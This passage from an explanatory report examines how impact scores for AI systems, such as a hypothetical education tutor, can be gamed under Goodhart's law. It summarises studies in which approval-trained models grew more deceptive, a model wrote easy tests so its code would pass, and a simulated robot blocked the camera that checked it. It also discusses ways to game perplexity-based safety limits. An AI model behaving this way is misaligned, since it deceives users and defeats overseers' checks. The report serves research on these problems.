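| Replacement between 2041 and 2050 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| No replacement by 2050 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

This is a rare case where one can prove today that one set of long-range forecasts is worse than another. The gain is small, though, and the check can't show whether the right answer is near 25%, since an adviser would pass by giving 1% for both dates or 90% for both.

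Forecasts of the same event can differ enormously depending on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events for comparison. These can't both be good estimates, but a government that had seen only one would not have known there was a problem.

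There is a little evidence that consistency and accuracy are correlated, as they were among Tetlock's nuclear experts. But forecasters who know about the consistency checks can satisfy them by choosing one number and calculating the rest from it. Researchers who trained a language model on forecasting questions found that its long-term predictions also became more consistent, but this doesn't establish that they became more accurate.

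### Near-term milestones

A forecaster's prediction for 2030 can be scored in 2030. That score helps evaluate the same person's forecast for 2050 only if the 2030 milestone is more likely under one view of 2050 than under another, and evaluators know roughly how much more likely.

Suppose the ministry puts the chance that the tutor will harm adult reasoning by 2050 at 20%. As a milestone, it chooses a fall by 2030 in pupils' scores on an exam taken without the tutor. If the chance of a fall is 60% when long-run harm is on its way and 20% when it isn't, then seeing a fall should raise the 20% to

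(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

and seeing no fall should lower it to about 11%. If the chance of a fall is 30% either way, the result should change nothing. The figures of 60% and 20% are themselves forecasts, and nobody can check them until some pupils have grown up.

It is hard to find short-run milestones that help show which long-run forecasts are right. XPT participants who were most and least worried about AI disagreed widely about extinction risk but agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the results on those indicators could do little to settle the argument. This may be one reason participants' short-run accuracy had no correlation with their views about 2100. The organisers plan to compare accuracy for 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would show directly whether people who forecast milestones accurately also forecast later outcomes accurately.

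A method called choice-matching uses milestones to reward honesty about the distant future. Lehmann's example pairs the share of energy that will come from fusion in 2100 with whether a company will pass some fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's reward depends partly on how accurately people with the same answer for 2100 predict the milestone. A fusion sceptic therefore does best by giving the same answer for 2100 as other sceptics, as long as they believe the two questions are related. A study in Warsaw paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their spending on reforestation. Only 54% of people surveyed thought the two rose together, and up to 25% thought one rose as the other fell.

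### Accuracy, agreement and coherence

Only ordinary prediction markets and milestones compare a forecast with events. A 30-year market resolves too late for anyone to correct their forecasts, and a milestone covers a different question from the one the ministry cares about. Reciprocal scoring, self-resolving markets and panel votes check whether a forecast agrees with other people's judgments, while consistency checks show whether a forecaster's answers fit together. Agreement is a reasonable guide when the group has already been accurate on similar questions, but no group has such a record for the effects of AI over 30 years.

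The ministry can still test the accuracy of some forecasts. If it introduces the tutor in randomly chosen schools first, its advisers can forecast the difference in 2030 exam results between those schools and the rest, and it can pay them according to how close their forecasts are to the measured difference. For the effect on adults in 2056, it could use reciprocal scoring to make the advisers work harder, but it should not treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

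## What happens when an impact score becomes a target

In the examples so far, the AI tutor's developer has not responded to the forecasts. Suppose the education ministry now announces that it will buy the tutor with the highest impact score, calculated from pupils' test results after one year. Developers then have a reason to raise those results, whether or not this helps the pupils when they are 35.

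Better teaching would raise test scores, but drilling pupils on the kinds of question in the test might be cheaper. If better teaching costs 10 million and drilling achieves the same score for 1 million, a developer that insists on better teaching may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Officials whose budget depends on the programme's success will also prefer whichever test makes the tutor look best.

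### Goodhart's law

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart, the simplest form of Goodhart's law, can occur without anyone behaving badly. Every score contains some error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. If a company tests 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best well-being score, some of that version's lead is probably due to chance.

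Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Pupils who practise with an AI tutor for 40 minutes a day may learn more than those who practise for 20, but a tutor that keeps them practising for five hours will leave them with too little sleep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this problem as harder to anticipate than noise, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

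Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. If keen pupils log in to their tutor every day and later earn more, a developer that gives prizes for logging in will raise the score without raising anyone's earnings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example about chatbots. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

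Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming of the score. For instance, a developer could set its AI tutor to require pupils to do the difficult steps themselves during the ministry's test year, then let it do those steps for them once the contract is signed.

A larger study would reduce the noise but do little about the other three problems. For example, it would measure the login rate more precisely without making logins any more useful.

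### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

Noise alone can make a high score almost meaningless. Imagine that the ministry scores 100 candidate tutors whose true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true effect plus independent noise with a standard deviation of s. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so for the winning tutor

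expected score = 2.51 × √(1 + s²)

expected true effect = 2.51 ÷ √(1 + s²)

| Standard deviation of the noise | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 0.2 |

As the noise increases, the winning tutor's score rises but its actual effect shrinks. Because forecasts usually become noisier at longer horizons, a ministry that picks tutors by their predicted effects in 25 years will select more for error than one that picks by predicted effects next year. The winner is still better on average than a tutor chosen at random, whose expected effect is zero.

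The trials that Bernard used to measure how noise grows suggest that, at 25 years, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.6 to 1.6 times that of the true effects. The winner's true effect would then be 2.1 at the low end of that range and 1.3 at the high end. A ratio of 3 is therefore more pessimistic than the trial data, though the effects of an AI tutor are probably harder to predict than those of a deworming campaign.

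The problem gets worse if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose 50 of the tutors are expected to produce benefits next year, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and the other 50 in 25 years, with a noise standard deviation of 3. On average, the best score will be about 3.2 in the first group and 7.1 in the second. The ministry will almost always choose from the second group, even though the top scorer there has an expected true effect of only 0.7, compared with 1.6 in the first. Shrinkage would correct this, but only if the ministry knew how noisy each score was. Without shrinkage, developers do better by promising benefits that are hard to check.

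A developer can also exploit noise in the scores by privately scoring 100 versions of its tutor and submitting the one with the highest score. An official who sees only that version's score of 7.9 cannot know about the other 99 versions.

These calculations assume that very large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how common such errors are. In what they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further eventually stops advancing the goal, and in the strong form it harms the goal. For example, if each score has a 2% chance of containing a blunder that adds 50 points, there is an 87% chance of at least one blunder among 100 tutors. The ministry would then buy a tutor whose score contains a blunder, and would do little better than if it had chosen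 at random.

### Notifications and the news feed

A participant in the workshop on long-term experiments described how a platform could overestimate how many users it will keep. In past experiments, users who were active after seven days tended to be active after 60 days too. A team that wants a good seven-day result could send everyone a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues report this as an illustration of "metric gaming" and give no measurements. As a hypothetical example, suppose 300 of 1,000 new users come back on day seven because they like the product, and half of them are still active on day 60. A notification brings back another 100 on day seven, but none of them are active on day 60. The old relationship predicts 400 × 0.5 = 200 active users on day 60, but there will be only 150.

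In 2018, Facebook began to favour news feed posts that were likely to attract comments, reshares and reactions between people, and presented the change as good for users' well-being. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were posting more outrage because it drew responses. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative.

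The 80% figure is one party's estimate, and politicians have reasons to blame Facebook for their own tone. Still, the documents are good evidence that the people being ranked noticed the new target and adapted to it. Because people adapt, a proxy may have to be tested again after launch. Comments may have been a fair sign of a worthwhile conversation before 2018, when fewer people were writing posts to provoke comments.

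Facebook's randomised experiment with weaker rules against low-quality posts is firmer evidence that a proxy can mislead. Users under the weaker rules saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but their activity eventually fell. A team rewarded on monthly figures would have had a reason to remove the rules.

### Models trained to win over an audience

A language model can learn to mislead without being instructed to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each time, a model wrote two messages from the same source material. Another language model played twenty audience members, who each explained what they thought of both messages and chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write messages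 like the one the majority chose. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task, and used a language model to check the messages for problems. The table gives results for the second version of the training. A trained model that was only as persuasive as its untrained version would win 50% of their contests.

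| Task and model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and a post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased. In all, nine of the ten combinations of model and problem got worse. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

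The simulated audience saw only the messages and could not check them, so the model was not penalized for false details. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. But in El and Zou's test with real people, participants also favored the trained model's version, choosing it in 520 of 925 pairs of Llama's product descriptions (56%).

Some of the increases are too small to mean much. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13, and it won hardly any more customers. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different versions of the training. In the version with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where misleading posts nearly tripled, from about 17 to about 49. The study shows that training for approval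 can make a model less honest, but it covered only two small models and had one exception in ten, so it can't show how often this happens.

An AI tutor trained on pupils' ratings could have the same problem, because a pupil who can't tell a correct explanation from a confident wrong one will rate both highly.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, two AI companies argued in public about a measure much simpler than an impact score. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Pachocki hopes the measure will inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

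The calculation starts from the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gives it 25% scores 1.39. Lower scores are better, so a company that wanted to stay within a limit on how well its model predicts would have to keep its score high.

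Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks. The first is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and ignores the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of capability:

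| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that the number is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, he argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to words that do occur, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler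 ones probably exist.

The number can mislead even if nobody cheats. David Manheim, who helped classify the forms of Goodhart's law, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the values of −ln(p) add up to 120 for each. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their averages per token are 0.92 and 0.67. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

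Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. If he is right, this is the most serious objection, because companies could follow the rule honestly and still make AI more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, especially once companies had a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

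Pachocki had himself listed progress outside pretraining as a difficulty and proposed using other measurements as well. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple limit would be good, since it would slow development and companies could improve the standard over time. So the dispute is mainly about how far the limit can rely on one number. Anyone with the model and a text can quickly calculate perplexity, but a score for a tutor's effect on adults in 25 years rests on proxies that nobody can check for decades, which leaves far more room for gaming.

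### What a score leaves out

A score also changes behaviour by leaving things out. Imagine a developer with 100 days to work on its tutor. A day spent on improving test results produces benefits worth 3, and a day spent on helping pupils work alone produces benefits worth 5, but only test results count towards the score.

| How the developer spends its time | Score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
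| 50 days on each | 150 | 400 |
| 100 days on test results | 300 | 300 |

The score doubles while the pupils lose a quarter of the benefit. Nobody has cheated, and the test results are accurate.

Slow effects are the most likely to be left out of the score, because the ministry has to calculate it before they appear. Effects spread thinly over many people are also easy to miss. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about 400 people in each group to detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, but 40,000 to detect a loss of 0.02. If the larger loss affects 10,000 pupils and the smaller one affects a million, the smaller one does ten times as much damage in total. A score that counts only statistically significant effects from ordinary studies would still include only the loss of 0.2.

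Other effects have no agreed measure. A ministry can count exam passes, but it would struggle to measure whether pupils still ask their friends for help. Leaving such effects out of the score treats them as zero, so including a rough estimate may be better. But the noise in that estimate also gives developers another way to score well by luck.

### The case for scoring anyway

The alternative to a score is usually somebody's judgment, which can also be wrong. An official who chooses a tutor after a sales presentation can be swayed by how good the presentation was. Even behavioural scientists tend to overestimate effects, and an official's hunch is unlikely to be more accurate. It is also harder to correct if it was never recorded, because nobody can check it against the result.

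Larsen and colleagues think an AI safety rule that limits perplexity is easier to game than one would like. They think it is still harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case (a document arguing that a system is safe), because the limit at least involves a concrete number.

The noise example partly supports them. Even with a noise standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring tutor is 0.8 better than one chosen at random, and an official would need some skill to match that without a score. But a shared score is more dangerous than a private one of the same accuracy, because publishing it gives every developer the same target. If 50 ministries each use their own judgment, they will make different mistakes, and a developer can't design one product to exploit all of them.

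### Making a score harder to game

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim describes some forms of the problem as unavoidable, so the realistic aim is to reduce it. Support for most of the remedies below comes more from reasoning and industry experience than from trials.

Using several measures reduces noise. Averaging nine independent scores cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 1, which raises the winning tutor's expected true effect from 0.8 to 1.8. Several measures also make some kinds of gaming visible. A second measure of capability showed that o3 was stronger than GPT-4.5 despite its worse perplexity. Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. But if all the measures are mathematics tests, a developer could raise them all by drilling.

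Hiding the measures makes it harder to prepare for them. If the ministry writes ten exams and picks one at random each year, a developer that drills pupils for a single exam will benefit only one year in ten. But an honest developer can't learn much from a score it doesn't understand. Platform companies that use complicated surrogate indices have found that decision-makers need to know why a score moved, and lose trust in it if nobody can tell them.

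Audits can catch gaming that the score doesn't reveal. For perplexity limits, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter gaming. If gaming wins a contract worth 10 million and auditors catch one case in five, a fine of more than 40 million will deter a developer interested only in money, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. Deciding what counts as gaming is harder. A company might change how its model divides up text for good technical reasons or to improve its score, just as a tutor might set daily revision because it works or because it raises the score.

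Delayed payment gives developers a stake in later results. The ministry could hold back part of the price until it has compared schools with and without the tutor after five years. The incentive weakens over longer periods. With interest at 4% and a 2% chance each year that the developer closes, a promise of 1 million is worth about 740,000 today if it is due in five years, but only about 230,000 if it is due in 25. The payment would also depend on an estimate of the tutor's effect, so the developer would have a reason to dispute the comparison.

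The remedy with the most support from industry is to keep checking the score against long-run experiments. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate index works well only for the kind of change it was built on, and that an index built from old notification experiments can go out of date as notifications change. A ministry could check every few years whether the tutors with the highest scores had produced the best later results, and replace any proxy that had stopped predicting them. A platform can run this kind of check within months, but the ministry would need five years, and by then a developer that updates its tutor every four weeks would have released about 65 new versions.

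It may also help to put less weight on small differences between scores. The ministry could use the score to shortlist ten tutors, then choose among them at random or on other grounds. With a noise standard deviation of 3, a random choice from the top ten has an expected true effect of about 0.55, compared with 0.8 for the top scorer. But developers would gain less from adding a few points to an already high score, and the ministry would be less likely to end up with a tutor that scored highest because it did something extreme.

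## Training AI systems on predicted consequences

A developer can train an AI tutor in a few months, but the tutor's pupils won't turn 35 for another 25 years. The long-term effects of its replies therefore appear too late to guide its training, so a developer who wants to train on those effects has to use predictions of them instead.

The prediction also has to be very fine-grained. Suppose an AI tutor gives a pupil 20 replies a day on 190 school days a year for 12 years, or about 45,600 in all, and raises the pupil's later earnings by 800 a year. The average reply then adds less than 0.02 a year to those earnings. To improve the tutor, the developer has to know which kinds of reply add more than that and which add less. If the predictor overrates every reply that praises independent thinking by 1 a year, the error is more than 50 times the average effect. Training will then teach the tutor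 to praise independent thinking even when pupils aren't doing any.

### A simulator of consequences

The prototype by Sun and colleagues is one attempt at such a predictor. Given a user's question and a first answer, a language model lists events that could result from that advice, then events that could result from each of those, and so on. One such event in the paper is "Increased public concern about AI job displacement". The search stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if every new event is unlikely.

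A program ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps only the top few. The language model then describes the groups these events would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. All this feedback goes into the prompt for the rewritten answer.

Running the search for every question is slow, because the number of events multiplies at each level. With three consequences per event, the fifth level alone has 243. Sun and colleagues therefore ran it on 12,000 prompts from an existing dataset and trained a model to produce the rewritten answers directly. The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers and minimises

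loss = −ln σ(β × (G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, G₂ is the same for the other answer, β is a constant (0.1 here), and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

This formula doesn't account for the size of the predicted harm or whether the prediction is correct, so a rewrite that averts a minor annoyance counts as much as one that averts a disaster.

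### What the simulator's results measure

Sun and colleagues compared the rewritten answers with those from other methods on three collections of safety tests, using 100 prompts from each. The table shows how often the rewritten answers beat those from "multi-agent debate", in which several copies of a model criticise one another. The columns give results for the two models that wrote the answers, and the averages are calculated from the other rows.

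| Test collection | Wins, Vicuna | Wins, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% | 99% |
| SafeRLHF | 76% | 61% |
| WildGuardMix | 54% | 50% |
| Average | 74% | 70% |

They also created 100 prompts to test for indirect harm, meaning harm that isn't obvious from the request. The simulator was over 20% better than the other methods at recognising which of these prompts could lead to harm.

Neither result shows that the simulator can predict the future. AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, which a model can refuse without predicting their consequences. The judge was another language model, GPT-4o, so a win means only that GPT-4o chose the rewritten answer. For the 100 new prompts, human annotators chose the labels after reading possible consequences drafted by a language model. The simulator's predictions may match those labels partly because language models tend to generate similar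 consequences.

The researchers checked the simulator against real events once. They described the plan behind Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software detected a test and temporarily changed how the engine ran, but left out the year and all names. The first answer helped with the plan. After the simulator predicted an investigation and a public outcry, the rewritten answer advised against it. But GPT-4o-mini's training data almost certainly covered the scandal, and the model could recognise it without the name. A fairer test would also include plans that looked just as risky but caused no scandal, to measure how often the simulator raises false alarms.

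Sun and colleagues also classified 71.6% of the errors they noticed in the predicted sequences as causal, meaning that one event did not plausibly lead to the next. This figure doesn't show how many sequences contained a causal error. Causal errors are the most damaging kind here because an impact forecast is a claim about cause and effect. They also accumulate along a chain. If each of five links independently has a 70% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 17% chance.

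Even good predictions didn't always improve the answer. One user asked how long a cousin should wait in the car during a robbery. The simulator correctly identified who would suffer. The rewritten answer urged the user to reconsider, but then recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

The study provides reasonable evidence that asking a model to consider consequences makes its answers more cautious, but almost no evidence about whether those consequences would have happened.

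### Language models as forecasters

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and language models have become much better forecasters since then. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks their progress with a continuing test called ForecastBench. In *ForecastBench* (2024), superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.096, while the best language model scored 0.122, about the same as the public's 0.121. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

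The superforecasters in this comparison last answered questions in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would do on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with people who stopped answering two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute also accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and has planned a new round of human forecasts.

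A head-to-head contest between people and programs shows a similar trend to ForecastBench. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

Some of the programs' accuracy may come from market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants had scored worse than that price by August, and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't reliably beaten it either. A developer predicting the effects of one tutoring reply would have no market price to start from.

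The questions are also much easier than questions about long-term impact. The 2024 results cover forecasts 7 to 180 days ahead, at most about a fiftieth of a 25-year horizon. Most such questions are about what will happen, but a training signal has to measure how a reply changes what happens.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tried both about a year earlier. A conditional question might ask how likely a market crash would be if one party won an election. Causal forecasts are even harder, because the condition and the outcome may share a cause. One remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for every combination of background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which a program could work through but no human panel would. At least one company does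 something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

Vivalt found that GPT-6 Astra forecast the effects of programmes tested in randomised trials more accurately than simple benchmarks did. But the model had a detailed research plan for each trial, and it would have no such plan when predicting the consequences of a single AI reply.

### Testing longer forecasts without waiting

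One way to test a 25-year forecast now is to ask a language model to forecast 2025 as if the year were 2000, but the model's training data already covers the years in between. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore information from after a cutoff date doesn't help, because the model can't reliably identify which information that is.

Information about the outcome can also leak through the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down and then gets less news coverage. Someone who later writes questions from news reports is less likely to ask about that company, so a model could do well just by assuming that any company in a question survived. Search engines also leak information about outcomes, even with a date limit. One search returned an old article about how the Electoral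 College works, which was relevant only because of the events at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Training a model only on old text avoids most of this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including Ranke-4B (with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946) and ChronoGPT (with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024). A model trained on nothing written after 1930 could in principle make 25-year forecasts that researchers can score today.

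Published tests of historical language models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, measure only surprise, meaning how improbable a short description of an event is under the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that historical models showed higher surprise for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model trained on text from before 1931. Its surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. This pattern is consistent with foresight fading over a few decades until none is left, but surprise can also be high because a description uses words that didn't exist in 1930.

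Old text is scarce and hard to clean, which limits how capable historical models can be. According to the technology news site The Decoder, training on standard machine transcriptions of old documents gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computing power. So even if a historical model forecast 1955 badly, a modern one might have done better. Historical models also can't be scored on how well they predict the effect of an action, because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

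In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. They save a game at turn 60, ask language models about later turns, then let the game continue. They can also copy the saved game, change one thing and play out both versions. This shows what would have happened without the change, which nobody can observe in real life. So far they have tried this with two changes, giving a civilisation 500 gold and turning its government into a republic, and they describe the results as demonstrations.

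On the ordinary questions, the models became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. Across nine models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, slightly better than the models' average at the longest horizon. For questions about quantities, such as the number of cities, the error grew nearly fivefold.

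Real societies are more complicated than Freeciv, and *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test based on the game, warns that good scores on it don't validate policy advice for humans. Some studies have compared simulated people with real ones. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This result covers what people think now rather than how a tutor would change them over decades.

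### When better models forecast worse

Choosing the most capable model available to predict impacts may be a mistake for some long-range forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked roughly 30 models for ranges of possible values instead of yes-or-no probabilities. In Freeciv, the more capable models gave better ranges at short horizons (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones at the longest horizon (−0.42).

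The reversal occurs when something grows faster and faster and then stops. More capable models are better at detecting the acceleration, but they extend it too far at the top of their forecast range. In simulated epidemics that grew explosively before declining, capability and accuracy correlated at −0.62. When the researchers replaced the explosive growth with steady growth and kept the crash, the correlation was +0.61. They found the same reversal in real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, including 1,339 measles seasons they had not selected for dramatic crashes.

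Background knowledge helped only sometimes. Telling models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a particular country fixed the problem, but telling them that the numbers reflected hyperinflation did not. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's response included the possibility that a currency reform could stabilise Brazilian prices, but its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

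Yes-or-no questions hide these errors. A model that predicts a million cases when there are 2,000 gets full marks on whether there will be more than 1,000. ForecastBench has relied on such questions, so a model that matches superforecasters on it could still make these errors. They could matter for predicting AI impacts because the use of a new tool often grows very rapidly at first. A predictor that extended the first two years of growth in AI tutoring for another 23 years could forecast enormous benefits or harms, and those few forecasts would dominate the average that the developer trains on.

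### Other ways to bring consequences into training

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with asking people to rate an AI assistant's answers straight away. A shopper who wants a television with a particular feature may give the assistant a high rating for saying that a model has it, before finding out that it doesn't. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for raising expectations. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the answer is rated only after a language model has simulated what happens next, such as the shopper buying the television and discovering that the feature is missing.

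The researchers tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Ordinary training made users more satisfied but left them worse off. Training on hindsight produced more honest assistants and better outcomes, including in a study with human participants. The researchers also give a mathematical argument that training on hindsight can help even when the AI's own model of the world generates the simulated outcomes.

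These consequences were easy to simulate, however, because a television either has the feature or doesn't, and the simulation could use the true product description. For the AI tutor, RLHS could reveal that a pupil who received the full answer fails a similar question the next day. But simulating the same pupil at age 35 would require knowledge about long-term effects that the developer lacks.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a different method in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at three successive steps, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, the first action is trained to maximise

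r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

Under MONA, it is trained to maximise

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's immediate judgment of how useful the action is likely to prove. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the AI gains nothing from plans whose benefits the overseer doesn't recognise.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write undemanding tests because they were easier to pass, but with MONA it kept writing useful ones. In a second experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would end the task when it did. With ordinary training, the robot learned to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward, which it did not learn to do with MONA.

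For example, MONA would stop an AI tutor from learning to make pupils dependent on it in autumn so that they rate it highly in spring. But it doesn't improve the overseer's forecasts. If the overseer wrongly believes that worked examples harm adult reasoning, the tutor will learn to avoid them. MONA can also make a system less capable, because the system can't discover a good long-term strategy that its overseer doesn't appreciate.

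Developers can avoid much of the forecasting by grading the steps a system takes, an approach called process supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with grading final answers. The two approaches led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but grading the steps reduced faulty reasoning more. In the paper's best system, 3.4% of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, down from a previous best of 14.0%.

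A tutoring step is harder to grade than a step in a sum, which can be checked immediately. But teachers have some evidence about good practice, and a developer could reward replies that let pupils attempt the next step themselves. The developer would then rely on one general belief about teaching, which researchers can test in ordinary trials, instead of forecasting the effects of each reply.

### What training does with an imperfect score

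In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the damage from Goodhart's law during training. They used a large model in place of human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model to score well with one of the smaller models, while tracking its score from the large model. Both scores rose at first, but later the large model's score fell while the smaller model's kept rising.

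When the language model improves by generating n answers and choosing the best-scoring one, the large model's score follows the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones. That measure equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. α and β depend on the quality of the imitation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results would be:

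| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

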